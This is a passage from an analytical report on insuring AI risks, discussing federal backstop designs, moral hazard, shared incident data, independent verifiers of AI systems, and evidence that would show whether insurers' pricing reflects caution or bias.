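CSIS, in a report funded by the nonprofit Fathom, recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop, like the one for nuclear power, and activate it only in stages. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which a private layer of about $500 million comes first, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions, and finally federal money.

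One objection to a federal backstop is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Trout and colleagues regard the American terrorism backstop as a subsidy in practice and cite evidence that it made insurers less careful. Having industry cover a large layer of losses before federal coverage begins would reduce the problem, because the companies that could prevent a loss would pay first.

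The trigger for a backstop is harder to define for AI. The nuclear scheme covers about a hundred reactors at known addresses, while AI models are part of millions of business processes. After the NotPetya malware attack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, and settled only in 2024. CSIS wants a law to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, but nobody has seen one, so the definition may not cover the one that happens. Abraham and Sharkey's view suggests that the backstop may be unnecessary. CSIS replies that an unused backstop would cost nothing, but its existence might lead insurers to take bigger risks.

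### Shared data and independent testing

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents, and governments to require reports of severe ones. CSIS similarly proposes a voluntary database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would copy the American aviation scheme in which pilots report near-accidents and receive some protection from penalties. Staff remove identifying details from those reports. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who are sceptical that cyber insurers made their customers safer, also want regulators to require standard reports.

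A medical example supports the idea. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American insurers began to pool their records of claims against anaesthetists, and doctors used these records to write safer procedures. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other improvements in medicine probably contributed, and anaesthesia changed much more slowly than AI does.

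The main obstacle to sharing claims data is that insurers see their records as an advantage over rivals. Trout and colleagues reply that AI data will go out of date too quickly to be worth keeping private. But that also makes the data less useful to share, unless the shared database is updated almost continuously. The database would also have to record what each incident cost and how many companies were exposed, which public databases rarely do.

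Independent testing addresses the problem that customers know more than insurers about their own risks. A 2026 Connecticut law lets the state license up to five *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that check AI systems against safety standards, in a voluntary trial from July 2027. A company that passes gains some advantage in court. Fathom, which paid for the CSIS report, developed the idea.

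The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers will choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds too generously before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS answers that the state will license the verifiers and that proposed rules would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a verifier that fails too many clients could still lose business to a more lenient one. An insurer that does its own tests has a stronger reason to be strict, since it pays the claims.

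### Observations that would separate caution from bias

If insurers are cautious, their loads on premiums for small, frequent errors should fall within months as error counts accumulate, and rise again when a customer changes its model. A load that hasn't changed after two years of steady error counts would be hard to explain without ambiguity aversion, expenses or weak competition.

Prices for covering a shared failure should fall much more slowly, because a quiet year is weak evidence about a rare event that hits everyone at once. A persistently high load on this risk is consistent with caution, but a rapid fall in price after a few quiet years would be a reason to worry, as it was for hurricane cover in Florida.

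If a chatbot and a human call centre make equally costly mistakes at the same measured rate, an insurer would still have reason to charge somewhat more for the chatbot, because one update can change all its answers at once. But insuring the call centre while refusing to cover the chatbot even with a cap on losses from updates looks like bias.

Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40 percent after engineering inspections, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent for good security. AI insurers that respond to evidence should similarly charge less for well-tested systems.

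If insurers use blanket exclusions because they can't trace the cause of a loss, we would expect them to narrow those exclusions for customers that keep reliable logs. If they don't, that explanation becomes less convincing.

Outsiders can't make most of these comparisons yet. Leung and colleagues found no AI insurer that publishes how its claims develop over time. Even without those records, the first large failure of a shared model will help test their view that shared models are the main limit on AI insurance. They say this view would be wrong if such a failure caused widespread losses among customers without seriously disrupting the insurance market.
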